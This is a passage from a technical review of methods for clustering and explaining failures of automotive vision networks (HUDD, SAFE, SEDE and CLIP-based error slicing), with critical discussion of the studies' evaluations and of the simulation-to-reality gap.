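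Attaoui and colleagues compared SAFE with HUDD on the same networks. For gaze, 86% of clusters matched a suspicious setting with both methods. For drowsiness, 100% matched with SAFE and 57% with HUDD, and for head pose, 90% and 88%. They trained and tested the networks ten times and reported the median for SAFE, but ran HUDD only once because calculating its distances took too long. For the gaze failures alone, HUDD has to compare about 14.4 million pairs of heatmaps.

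### What each method needs to know

| Requirement | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Failed images | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and activations of the network under test | Yes | No |
| LRP software for each type of layer | Yes | No |
| An output from which to trace relevance | Yes | No |
| A separate pre-trained network | No | Yes |

A carmaker that buys a finished network from a supplier may have no access to its weights, in which case it can use SAFE but not HUDD. However, SAFE's clusters contain no information about how the network works. If two networks failed on exactly the same images, SAFE would produce the same clusters for both, even if the networks failed for different reasons.

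Neither method transfers directly to the example car. HUDD traces relevance back from an output, and a missed pedestrian has no box to start from. For a network that locates points on a face, Fahmy and colleagues started from the point with the largest error. The example car's engineers could similarly start from the pedestrian score for the part of the image where the man stands.

SAFE works poorly for small objects. In a camera image 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree horizontal field of view, a man 1.8 m tall who is 78 m away is about 26 pixels high. Scaling the image down to a width of 224 pixels leaves him less than 5 pixels high. The features from VGG-16 would then mostly reflect the street, so SAFE would group images with similar streets instead of similar pedestrians. To avoid this, engineers would have to crop each image to the area around the missed person before applying SAFE.

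### The comparison of 99 pipelines

HUDD and SAFE are two of many possible ways to combine features, dimensionality reduction and a clustering algorithm. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) tested 99 such combinations, or pipelines, on six networks. Four of the networks monitor the inside of a car for gaze, drowsiness, head pose and children left on the rear seat. The other two use road images, one to predict steering angles and one to locate other cars.

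Nobody knows the true cause of an ordinary failure for certain, so the researchers took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them so that it failed. Depending on the network, they added noise or blur, darkened or shrank the image, covered part of the face with a hand, a mask or glasses, or put an unfamiliar object on the rear seat. There were 29 combinations of network and cause, each with 20 to 90 images. The researchers mixed these images with ordinary failures and ran the pipelines on the combined set.

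The purity of a cluster is the largest share of its images that have the same known cause:

P = max_f (n_f / n)

where n_f is the number of images with cause f and n is the size of the cluster. Coverage is the share of known causes for which at least one cluster consists of 90% or more images with that cause. A cluster of 18 blurred and two dark images has a purity of 90% and covers blur. With one more dark image its purity falls to 86%, and it covers nothing. The researchers left out clusters that contained only ordinary failures.

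The best pipelines combined UMAP and DBSCAN with a network pre-trained on ImageNet. UMAP is a dimensionality-reduction method designed to keep each image near its closest neighbours. Here it reduced each image to two coordinates.

| Source of features, with UMAP and DBSCAN | Average purity | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| Inception-V3 | 90.7% | 100% |

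Training the pre-trained networks further on the test images lowered purity. Those images did not contain the added causes, so the networks became better at distinguishing other things, such as gaze directions.

Heatmaps also did worse in this test. Noise, blur and darkness affect the whole image, but a heatmap mainly shows which parts of it influenced the output. If one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another has a shadow on the eyes, their heatmaps can differ even though blur caused both failures.

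The choice of causes therefore put heatmaps at a disadvantage. It also made the task fairly easy for the pre-trained networks, since blur with a radius of 30 pixels is easy to see. For the two networks that process road images, every added cause changed the whole picture. The study does not show whether the same pipelines would separate failures caused by a distant pedestrian's dark coat from those caused by an unusual posture.

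Attaoui and colleagues also tested the pipelines on ordinary failures of the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks, inferring likely causes from simulator settings. VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN covered all of the causes, with a purity of 87%. HUDD's heatmaps with the same two algorithms covered 91%, with a purity of 92%. These coverage figures are not comparable with those in the table, because a cause counted as covered if it was the most common one in a cluster, without the 90% threshold. Running both pipelines is worthwhile if engineers have access to the network.

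### Rare causes

In the main test, every cause for a given network had the same number of images. Real failures are less evenly distributed, so the researchers created ten more sets for each network with random numbers of images per cause. They called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18% of the failures, the median share.

| Pipeline | Coverage of frequent causes | Coverage of infrequent causes |
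|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% | 85% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 99% | 82% |
| VGG-16, UMAP, K-means | 87% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, K-means | 77% | 34% |

K-means, a common clustering algorithm, tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it scatters the images of a rare cause among other clusters. DBSCAN can form small clusters if they are dense enough. The VGG-16 pipeline with DBSCAN covered more than 90% of the causes that accounted for 5% to 20% of failures, but no pipeline did well on causes that accounted for less than 5%.

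The causes described as infrequent in this study are still quite common by the standards of safety analysis. According to its abstract, the results hold for causes found in a small percentage of the failures, but this is true only down to about 5%. If the example car's network fails on 600 test images and 12 of them show someone kneeling at dusk, that cause accounts for only 2% of the failures. Engineers who suspect a cause rarer than 5% should search for it directly.

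### When clusters and causes do not match

One cause often produces several clusters. The VGG-16 pipeline with DBSCAN produced 174 clusters for the 28 causes it covered, or about six per cause. Attaoui and colleagues consider this acceptable because an engineer can view a cluster as a short animation, which they count as no more work than looking at one image. On this basis, they estimate that the pipeline saves 91% of the work of looking at every image. If engineers looked at five images per cluster instead, they would see up to 870 of the 1,990 altered images, and the saving would fall to about 56%.

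Splitting failures with the same cause into several clusters can be useful. SAFE put faces with a hidden left eye and faces with a hidden right eye into separate clusters, which could reveal that the training data lack one of the two. But an engineer who considers each cluster separately may dismiss them all as minor and miss a large problem.

The opposite error is a cluster that mixes images with different causes. For the rear-seat network, the average purity of the VGG-16 pipeline was only 80%. A single image can also have several causes. If everyone in a cluster wears a dark coat at dusk, engineers cannot tell from the cluster whether the coat, the dusk or the combination is responsible. The 99-pipeline study made only one alteration to each image, so it did not test this case.

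Other failures do not belong to any meaningful cluster. DBSCAN can set them aside as noise, but HUDD must assign every failure to a cluster, and Fahmy and colleagues acknowledge "spurious clusters" of diverse images without a clear common cause. A failure also may not have a simple cause. Shadows, for example, depend on head angle, lamp position and light intensity together. Attaoui and colleagues could link only 865 of the 1,580 ordinary head-pose failures to a likely cause in the simulator settings. They left the other 45% out of their test on ordinary failures, so the full coverage they report applies only to failures they could already explain. Engineers should look at the noise images one by one, because a failure that occurs only once in the test set may still be dangerous.

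People can misread even a pure cluster. In the SAFE study, 19 doctoral students each looked at 5, 10 and 15 images from different clusters and chose the common feature from a list. They were right in 89% of cases with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen. The differences are not statistically significant, but they give no reason to think that looking at more images helps. The researchers suggest that larger samples contain more images that do not fit. The students had little experience of the subject, but their list contained the expected answers. An engineer has no such list for a new cluster and may notice the coats but not the wet road. Later methods try to rely less on the engineer's visual judgement. SEDE, for instance, describes each cluster by ranges of simulator settings, and other methods generate captions.

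HUDD and SAFE also cluster only the failures, so they don't show whether a feature is more common among failures than among successes. Suppose 45 of the 50 missed pedestrians in a cluster are on a wet road. If 90% of the pedestrians the network detected are also on wet roads, because the recordings come from a rainy month, then the number of wet roads in the cluster is not evidence that they caused the misses. Engineers can make this comparison themselves for any feature they can label.

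Video can also produce a cluster from a single encounter. The example car's network misses the man in the dark coat in about thirty consecutive images. These almost identical images would probably form a dense cluster by themselves, and everything in them would be a common feature, including the parked van behind him. Engineers can prevent this by reducing each encounter to one or two images before clustering.

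The term "root-cause cluster" is therefore too strong, because a cluster at best points to a potential triggering condition. It does not show why the network is weak under that condition, and Attaoui and colleagues say that SAFE has no mechanism for finding this out.

### Counting clusters as faults

Some recent work uses clusters to estimate how many distinct faults a test set reveals. *CAFD* (2026), a paper on detecting faults in DNNs, notes that two test sets with the same number of failures can reveal different numbers of faults, because many failures may come from only a few faults. It defines a fault as a distinct root cause and estimates the number of faults by clustering VGG-16 features of the failed inputs.

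Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, also counted each cluster as one fault and tested whether this was justified. They retrained a network on 85% of the failures in one cluster and measured how much its accuracy improved on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. They did this for three randomly chosen clusters in each of four tasks.

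| Task | Average gain on the same cluster | Average gain on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67 points | 21 points |
| Steering angles | 87 points | 19 points |
| Android malware | 81 points | 32 points |
| Film reviews | 79 points | 16 points |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that each cluster represents a unique fault. Their results show that inputs in the same cluster tend to respond to the same remedy, which is better evidence of a shared fault than visual similarity is. But retraining on an image usually helps with nearly identical images, whatever caused the failure. The other clusters also improved by 16 to 32 points, so the faults may not be entirely separate. The table averages over all the other clusters, so it could hide one that improved greatly because it had the same cause as the cluster used for retraining.

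The researchers also show that inputs in a good cluster have similar feature values, but this adds little because the algorithm grouped the inputs by those features.

The 99-pipeline study, in which the causes were known, produced about six clusters per cause, so counting clusters would have overstated the number of faults about sixfold. Cluster counts can also mislead when comparing two test sets if the overstatement differs between them. A test set that shows one cause against many backgrounds could produce more clusters than one with several causes and a uniform background, and would then appear to have found more faults.

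## Describing a group of failures by simulator settings

Fahmy and colleagues developed SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs) to find "hazard-triggering events". SEDE describes a cluster of images by ranges of simulator settings, such as "head turned by more than 50 degrees", so engineers no longer have to spot by eye what the images have in common. Developers can also use such a range to generate more training images.

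Real photographs have no recorded settings, such as the direction of the light, so SEDE searches for simulated images that affect the network in much the same way as the photographs in the cluster and takes the settings from those. If the failed test images came from a simulator, as SMIRK's did, the settings are already known, so engineers can cluster the failures and learn rules from them directly. They need SEDE's searches only if there are too few failures to learn from.

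### Linking photographs to simulated images

SEDE is designed for networks that developers train on simulated images and then fine-tune on a smaller number of real ones, because real images are expensive to collect and label. The final test uses real images, and SEDE uses the training simulator to explain the failures.

Fahmy and colleagues used two simulators from IEE, which supplies in-car sensors. IEE-Faces has 13 settings, including the positions of the camera and lamp and three angles of the head, and takes 20 seconds to draw an image. IEE-Humans draws more realistic people, has 23 settings, including age, eye colour and freckles, and takes 100 seconds per image.

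SEDE starts with the clusters from HUDD, which groups failed images by how much each neuron contributed to the wrong output. To find out whether a simulated image belongs to a cluster, SEDE runs it through the network under test, calculates its heatmap and compares this with the heatmap of the cluster's medoid. The medoid is the photograph with the smallest average distance to the others in the cluster. The formula for a cluster C and a simulated image i is

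D(C, i) = d(i, medoid of C) / radius of C

where d is the Euclidean distance between two heatmaps and the radius is the distance from the medoid to the farthest photograph in the cluster. An image belongs to the cluster if D is at most 1.

Suppose the heatmaps have only two values, and a cluster contains three photographs with heatmaps (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3). The second photograph is the medoid, and the radius is 0.14. A simulated image with the heatmap (0.85, 0.25) is 0.07 from the medoid, so D is 0.5 and the image belongs to the cluster. An image with the heatmap (0.5, 0.5) is 0.42 from the medoid, so D is 3 and the image is outside the cluster.

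Dividing by the radius adjusts the test for how tight or loose a cluster is, but gives a single photograph a lot of influence. If HUDD had wrongly added a photograph four times as far from the medoid as the others, the radius would be four times as large, and the second simulated image would belong to the cluster too.

SEDE also needs access to the network's weights, because it relies on heatmaps throughout. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) presents it alongside SAFE, which works without the weights. A carmaker that can only use SAFE would have to replace SEDE's distance formula with one based on SAFE's image features, and SEDE's evaluation did not cover that combination.

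### Three searches per cluster

SEDE finds suitable images with genetic algorithms, representing each candidate image as a list of simulator settings. The algorithm starts with random lists, combines pairs of them and changes some values at random. The simulator renders an image from each new list, and the algorithm scores these images, keeps the best and repeats. Fahmy and colleagues used populations of 25 images and 100 rounds per search.

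The first search looks for varied images that belong to the cluster, whether or not the network fails on them. It scores an image outside the cluster by its distance D, which is above 1, and an image inside by its similarity, at most 1, to the nearest other image in the population. Lower scores are better, so the search first moves images into the cluster and then makes them more varied.

Variety among the images matters because they might otherwise share features by accident. If the search produced only people with blue eyes and heads turned 45 degrees, eye colour would look like part of the cause.

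This search uses an algorithm called PaiR (Pairwise Replacement). While any image in the population lies outside the cluster, PaiR replaces the worst image with a better new one. Once all the images are inside, it compares each new image only with the existing image whose settings are most similar, and replaces that image if doing so makes the population more varied.

The published distance formula contains an error that matters for reimplementing the search. Fahmy and colleagues define the distance between two lists of settings as the cosine of the angle between them, which gives identical lists a distance of 1. The rest of the procedure makes sense only if the distance is 1 minus the cosine.

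The second search takes each image from the first as a target and looks for a failing image close to it. The scores lead candidates through four stages:

| Candidate image | Score | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the cluster | Above 4 | A heatmap closer to the medoid's |
| Inside the cluster, but closer to another target | 2 to 3 | Settings closer to the target's |
| Inside and closest to its target, but the network is correct | 1 to 2 | Less certainty in the network's output |
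| Inside and closest to its target, and the network is wrong | 0 to 1 | Settings closer to the target's |

The third search starts from these failing images and looks for the most similar images that the network handles correctly. The passing images don't have to belong to the cluster, because the network may fail on every image in it.

The passing images should be almost identical to the failing ones so that a rule can identify which setting causes the failure and at roughly what value. Suppose the network fails on a head turned 52 degrees with the lamp on the left, and passes on a head facing forward with the lamp on the right. Either the head or the lamp could have caused the failure, and the critical head angle could be anywhere between 0 and 52 degrees. If the network instead passes on a head turned 49 degrees with the lamp in the same place, the lamp cannot account for the difference,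 and the critical angle for this lamp position is between 49 and 52 degrees.

### Learning rules with PART

After the searches, SEDE has the settings for every simulated image and a record of whether the network failed on it. A rule-learning algorithm called PART turns these data into a short list of if-then rules. PART builds part of a decision tree, which splits the images by one setting at a time, for example into heads turned more or less than 50 degrees. It takes the branch end that covers the most images and converts the path to it into a rule. It then discards the tree, sets aside the images the rule covers and repeats the process on the rest until every image is covered.

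Fahmy and colleagues give this example for head pose. The turn is to the person's left, and the tilt is sideways.

| Rule | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turned more than 50.34° | Network fails |
| 2 | Turned less than 13.34° | Network passes |
| 3 | Tilted more than 60° and turned more than 30° | Network fails |
| 4 | Tilted 60° or less | Network passes |
| 5 | Anything else | Network fails |

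The order of the rules matters because the first rule that applies decides the prediction. For example, suppose two heads are both turned 45 degrees, but one is tilted 65 degrees and the other 20. Rules 1 and 2 apply to neither. Rule 3 applies to the first head, so the prediction is that the network fails on it. Rule 3 does not apply to the second head but rule 4 does, so the prediction is that the network passes.

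A third head, turned 20 degrees and tilted 65, matches none of the first four rules, so rule 5 applies and predicts a failure. The 30-degree limit in rule 3 has no effect on the predictions, because rule 5 covers the heads that rule 3 leaves out. An engineer who read rule 3 by itself could mistake 30 degrees for a safe limit. Together, the rules predict that the network fails if the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees, or if it is turned at least 13.34 degrees and tilted more than 60.

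SEDE doesn't simplify the list in this way. It takes each rule that predicts a failure, adds the condition that no earlier rule applies, and joins the results with "or". The resulting expression is correct but hard to read, so engineers should simplify it before using it in a safety analysis.

PART also leaves out any setting that has the same range in failing and passing images. If everyone in a cluster is looking up, the near-identical passing images will show people looking up too, so PART will leave out that setting. SEDE therefore adds the lowest and highest values among the failing images for every setting that PART omitted. In the example, this adds the condition that the head is raised by more than 10 degrees.

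These added ranges are weaker evidence than PART's rules. They come from at most 25 failing images per cluster and partly reflect which images the search generated. If the network also fails on people looking straight ahead, but the search generated no such images, the range will be too narrow and engineers will underestimate how often drivers meet the condition. A range for freckles or eye colour may be unrelated to the failures.

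### Results for three in-car networks

Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on three networks. Two of them sort head poses into nine classes, such as "turned left" or "looking up", one trained with IEE-Faces and the other with IEE-Humans. The third, also trained with IEE-Faces, locates 27 points on the face, such as the corners of the mouth. For this network, an image counts as a failure if the average error is 4 pixels or more.

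HUDD grouped the failures on real test images into 31 clusters. The first search found simulated images for 27 of them. The second search found no failing images for one of the 27, which left 26 clusters to analyse. PaiR's advantage over existing algorithms was small at this stage. With the same computing time, the standard genetic algorithm NSGA-II reached 23 clusters, and a variant designed to produce diverse test images reached 26.

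To check the rules, the researchers generated 500 new simulated images for each cluster, choosing settings at random within the learned ranges. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on 500 simulated images from the whole range of settings.

| Network | Clusters | Accuracy on random images | Accuracy inside the learned ranges | Average over clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
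| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 7 | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% | 50.0% |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 10 | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% | 49.2% |
| Facial points, IEE-Faces | 9 | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% | 26.0% |

Accuracy was lower inside the ranges for all 26 clusters, and the drop was statistically significant for 25. The average drop was about 30 percentage points, but only 17 for the facial-point network.

The network is therefore more likely to fail inside the learned ranges, but it does not always fail there. The two head-pose networks still handled about half of the images inside the ranges correctly, and for one cluster they handled almost 80% correctly.

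This imprecision may arise partly because failures often depend on how several settings combine. In 20 of the 26 clusters, at least a quarter of the settings had less than half the variance they had in random images, which suggests that the failures need a particular combination. But each rule limits every setting separately. For example, a network might fail when the lamp is on the side the face is turned away from, because a shadow then covers the face. A rule that allows heads turned 40 to 60 degrees either way and lamps on either side includes all the failures, but half of the combinations it covers have no shadow. PART can approximate such a relationship with several rules, but it needs enough images to find them.

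SEDE also takes a lot of computing time. With IEE-Faces, the three searches took an average of 40, 20 and 20 hours, apparently per cluster. With IEE-Humans, they took 200, 100 and 100 hours, because each image takes five times as long to draw. At 400 hours each, the 11 clusters of the second head-pose network would take about six months if the searches ran one after another. Engineers can run the searches in parallel, and could stop them earlier. For this network, PaiR had reached all 11 clusters after 20 hours and spent the rest of the first search making the images more varied.

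### Retraining on images from the unsafe ranges

Fahmy and colleagues also used the learned ranges to generate simulated images for further training, 50 per cluster, or between 350 and 500 for each network. The simulator labels these images automatically, so nobody has to mark the head pose by hand. The researchers added 5% of the original simulated training images and all of the real ones, and continued training from the existing weights. They kept the share of simulated images low because simulated faces are unnaturally regular, and too many of them could make the network worse at recognising real people.

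They compared this with two alternatives that used the same number of new images. The first, HUDD, started with a randomly generated set of simulated images and selected those closest to the centre of each cluster. The second used random simulated images. For each method they retrained the network three times, kept the most accurate version and repeated the procedure ten times. The table shows the average accuracy on real test images.

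| Network | Before retraining | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial points, IEE-Faces | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |

SEDE improved accuracy by 4.5 to 18.7 percentage points and beat HUDD by 6 to 10 points. With the simpler simulator, the two alternatives made the networks worse. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that IEE-Faces rarely produces difficult images at random, so the additional images were mostly easy ones. This explanation is plausible for the head-pose network, which fails on only 13% of random IEE-Faces images, but less so for the facial-point network, which fails on 57%.

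The size of the gains is uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers chose the best of three retrained networks by its accuracy on the same test images they used to report the result, which favours networks that happened to do well on those images. Second, the clusters came from failures on those images, so SEDE generated training images that resembled the cases on which it was later tested. HUDD had both advantages too, so the comparison with HUDD is fairer than the comparison with random images. A new set of real test images would show how much of the improvement remains.

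Despite these problems, the retraining results are the best evidence that the learned ranges are related to real failures. The additional training images were all simulated, but the networks became more accurate on photographs. The results don't show whether each rule was right, because the researchers report only the overall accuracy, not the change in each cluster. The rules describe the network before retraining, so engineers can't assume that the same ranges are still unsafe afterwards.

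### What the simulator leaves out

SEDE can describe a failure only in terms of settings that the simulator has. Fahmy and colleagues suspect that the people in one cluster caused failures because they wore jewellery, which IEE's simulator cannot draw. The second search found no failing images for that cluster, so the problem was at least visible. The result could be more misleading if the simulator can produce failures with similar heatmaps in some other way. SEDE would then return a rule about, say, lamp position, and the engineer could not tell from the rule that the real cause was an earring.

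The first search could not reach four clusters, so engineers know only that the simulator did not reproduce those failures. All four came from the two networks trained with IEE-Faces, which has fewer settings, and Fahmy and colleagues attribute the problem to their limited control over the simulator. Engineers need to inspect these clusters manually, because a failure that is hard to simulate may still be common on the road.

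The head-pose networks were also poor examples of what a carmaker might put into a car, since they were only about 51% accurate on real images before retraining. These images came from BIWI, a public set of photographs of 20 people, only two of whom were photographed close enough to the camera to resemble drivers. The researchers used 476 images of one person for fine-tuning and 500 of the other for testing, so every real head-pose failure in the study shows the same person. If the networks failed because of the shape of this person's face or the lighting in the recording, SEDE could still have attributed the failures to head angles.

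The simulated images also gave a very different picture of the networks' reliability from the real ones, and not always in the same direction.

| Network | Accuracy on simulated test images | Accuracy on real test images |
|---|---|---|
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 87.1% | 51.7% |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 85.2% | 51.0% |
| Facial points, IEE-Faces | 43.2% | 80.1% |

Tests on simulated images greatly overestimated the performance of the head-pose networks and greatly underestimated that of the facial-point network. Some of the difference may come from a different mix of head positions in the simulated and real test sets. Whatever the cause, a failure rate measured inside a learned range in the simulator is not an estimate of the failure rate in a real car.

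Fahmy and colleagues checked their rules only on simulated images. They could have partly checked them on real ones, because BIWI includes a measured head angle for each photograph. They could have compared the network's accuracy on real images whose head angles fell inside a learned range with its accuracy on the rest. However, with 500 images of one person, some ranges would have contained very few photographs.

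### Whether simulated failures carry over to reality

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simulator can create false alarms, when a simulated failure does not occur in reality, and false confidence, when the simulator does not reveal a failure that does. Both could affect the ranges in SEDE's rules. Engineers would work on harmless conditions if a range were too wide, and the safety analysis would omit dangerous conditions if it were too narrow.

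Suppose the example car's engineers use a simulator that leaves out the random variation in the light reaching each pixel. The man's dark coat would then stand out from the road more clearly than in a real camera image at dusk. The engineers might conclude from SEDE's output that the network fails only below 5 lux, although on a real road it already fails at 15 lux. A simulator that draws reflective strips as plain white tape likewise could not reproduce the glare that may have confused two of the cars in Kidd and Spivey's tests.

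*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) gives an idea of how large the second problem can be by comparing the effects of perturbations (disturbances) in simulation and on a physical robot. The simulation revealed only 67% of the perturbations that caused physical failures. Another 28 perturbations looked harmless in simulation but made the real robot leave its permitted area. Possible explanations include differences in sensor noise, lighting and friction. The experiment shows that the absence of failures in simulation is weak evidence of safety, but the 67% figure applies to one robot and one simulator, so it should not be used to correct the results of a car simulator.

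For a method like SEDE, it matters how much of the gap between simulation and reality comes from the images and how much from the vehicle's movement. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) separated the two with a small car on indoor tracks. They ran matching tests in four setups: entirely in simulation, with the real car responding to simulated images, with virtual obstacles inserted into the real camera images, and entirely in reality. Some failures did not carry over from one setup to another, and differences in the sensor data affected the driving more than differences in the car's movement. The setup with virtual obstacles came closest to the real tests. An indoor track has no rain or low sun, so the experiment probably leaves out much of what makes outdoor images hard to simulate.

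*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports similar problems from practitioners, who pointed to differences in materials, reflections and sensor behaviour. A simulator good enough for testing how a car plans its route may therefore be unsuitable for testing how it perceives pedestrians.

SEDE has some protection against this because it requires simulated images to produce a similar heatmap in the network under test, rather than selecting them by appearance. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* that such a comparison adds information. They took 96 real road images and had ten image generators each produce a synthetic version of every image. Three networks then processed the real and synthetic images, one to choose a steering angle, one to find the drivable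 area and one to find lane lines. For each image, the researchers looked for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount, and recorded which pixels had to change.

Of the 2,880 comparisons, 426 ranked high for similarity in appearance and output but also high for differences in the pixels that mattered to the network. That count depends on where the researchers set the limits. Regardless of the limits, similar appearance and similar output were at best weakly related, across the whole set, to whether the network relied on the same parts of the scene. The network can therefore miss both the man in the dark coat and a simulated pedestrian who looks like him, but for different reasons.

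In the same study, Safaei and colleagues used a second method to identify the important parts of an image, and for two of the three networks it did not reliably rank the generators in the same order. SEDE's heatmaps come from a single method, layer-wise relevance propagation. A simulated image that belongs to a cluster under this method might not belong to it under another. Repeating the comparison with a second method would be a useful check, at least for the clusters that matter most to safety.

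Another approach is to make simulated images more realistic. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, note that many environments, including the car interiors on which SEDE was tested, lack sufficiently realistic simulators. Their method, DESIGNATE, uses the simulator to produce a map that labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. A generative adversarial network (GAN) then turns the map into a realistic street scene. A GAN is a pair of networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real photographs. Retraining a road-scene network on the resulting images raised its accuracy by eight percentage points.

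This realism makes failures harder to explain. In the street-scene tests, the search controlled only the position and orientation of the car, while the GAN filled in the light and the surfaces. If the network failed because of a shadow that the GAN had added, no rule could mention the shadow, because the simulator would have no setting for it. The GAN can also draw a scene that no longer matches the simulator's labels, for example by turning a distant pedestrian into part of a wall. The network would then be right to report no pedestrian, but the test would count this as a failure.

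## Describing failures in words, and testing whether the named condition is the cause

SEDE needs a simulator that matches the network's training images, which many systems lack. A carmaker may have only road photographs, with no record of the lighting or people's clothing. Software can then compare the images the network got wrong with sentences such as "an image taken at night" and pick out the sentences that fit those images better than those it got right.

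A sentence chosen in this way names a condition that correlates with failure. To repair the network, engineers also need to know whether the condition causes the failures.

### Images and sentences in one space

These methods rely on vision-language models such as CLIP, which developers train on pictures with captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and turns a sentence into another list of the same length. Training brings each picture's embedding close to that of its own caption. The usual measure of closeness between an image embedding u and a sentence embedding v is their cosine similarity:

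cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

An error slice is a group of inputs that share a recognisable feature and on which a network performs badly. Spotlight (2022) searched the network's own embeddings for dense regions with high error, but a person then had to work out what the images in each region had in common. Domino (2022) searched CLIP's embeddings instead, grouping images with similar wrong outputs and retrieving text that matched each group. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which reviews these methods, describes slices without an explanation as being of limited use for debugging. The method in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) kept a person involved throughout to steer the search towards weaknesses outside the existing test set.

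Domino's descriptions can be too general to act on. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied Domino to a network that failed to recognise some celebrity portraits as showing a person. Domino's top slice contained 64% of these failures, but its description did not identify what was special about them.

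### Contrasting hard images with easy ones

In *What could go wrong?* (2024), Csurka, Hayes and colleagues tested a network that assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or person. They trained it on Cityscapes, a set of daytime, clear-weather photographs from 50 European cities. One of their test sets, ACDC, contains images taken in fog, rain and snow, and at night. Their method has five steps.

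1. Divide the test images by the network's confidence. An image is "hard" if the network's uncertainty is more than 0.2 standard deviations above average and "easy" if it is more than 0.2 below. The method ignores the rest.
2. Compute CLIP embeddings and cluster the hard and easy images separately, into 15 clusters each. The average embedding of a cluster is its prototype.
3. Calculate the similarity between every prototype and each of 148 handwritten sentences about weather, light, road and image quality.
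4. For each hard cluster, find the closest easy cluster and select three sentences that fit the hard one better.
5. Combine the sentences from all hard clusters into one list.

The closest easy cluster usually shows similar streets, so the comparison removes what the two clusters have in common. The simplest version of step 4 subtracts the easy cluster's similarity to each description from the hard cluster's. Suppose the hard cluster has a similarity of 0.27 to "night" and 0.26 to "rain", while the closest easy cluster has 0.26 and 0.19. The differences are 0.01 and 0.07, so the method selects "rain", although "night" describes the hard cluster slightly better.

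To check the selected sentences, Csurka and colleagues needed a rule for which sentences describe a real weakness:

S* = {s : ω_s < ω_avg − β}

Here ω_avg is the network's average performance over all test images, and ω_s is its average over the images to which sentence s applies. The margin β is 0.2 times the standard deviation of the performance. If the overall average is 60% and the standard deviation is 15 points, a sentence counts only if the network averages below 57% on the images to which it applies.

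The table shows some results for ACDC. "Without contrast" means the method simply took the three sentences closest to each hard prototype.

| Sentence: "An image ..." | Real weakness by the rule | Selected without contrast | Selected by contrasting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| taken at night | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| taken at dusk | Yes | No | 0 of 3 |
| taken in foggy weather | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
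| taken in rainy weather | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| of a tunnel | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| with rail track on the road | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |

All three contrasting methods missed night because the closest easy clusters also contained night images. All three named fog and two also named rain, although performance in these conditions was not quite low enough to satisfy the rule. An engineer who relied on these methods would have investigated the weather instead of darkness.

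Part of the problem is that the first step divides the images by the network's confidence, and a network can be confident and wrong. When Csurka and colleagues divided the images by actual performance instead, the contrasting methods found night, evening and dusk, but no longer found rail tracks and motion blur. Engineers who have the correct answers should run both versions.

A method of this kind can select only sentences on its list, so if nobody writes "a person in a dark coat", the coat will not appear in the results. A longer list doesn't always help. Csurka and colleagues also tried 1,016 sentences from a language model, which included near-duplicates such as "mesmerizing moonlight" and "enigmatic night". With only three sentences selected per cluster, the methods found a much smaller share of the sentences that satisfied the rule.

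### Attributes fixed in advance

Engineers who already know which conditions matter in the ODD can search for failures under those conditions. Gannamaneni and colleagues use CLIP to label each pedestrian with attributes from a predefined list, such as clothing colour and occlusion. The SliceLine algorithm then groups the pedestrians by single attributes and pairs of attributes, and ranks the groups by error rate and size. For a detector tested on BDD100k, a large set of driving images, the worst of the five top-ranked groups contained 14% of the pedestrians and had an estimated error rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred among the weak groups of two of the three networks they tested on traffic scenes.

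The search excluded pedestrians who occupied few pixels, partly because CLIP labels them unreliably and partly because size would otherwise have dominated it. This filter might have removed the man in the dark coat at 78 m.

A language model can help draw up the list. For *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), GPT-5.5 Thinking proposed risky conditions for pedestrian perception, which the researchers then reviewed and pruned. Each condition had to be measurable from timestamps, image statistics, detector outputs or simple rules. This requirement makes the list practical but favours conditions that are easy to measure.

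Fixed attributes describe relationships poorly. "Bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not add up to "a bicycle partly hidden by a person". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, a different team from the one that counted clusters as faults, therefore test whole phrases. A language model proposes hypotheses from general knowledge and from captions of the test images. A vision-language model then answers yes or no for each object, and the method converts the scores z for the two answers into a number between 0 and 1:

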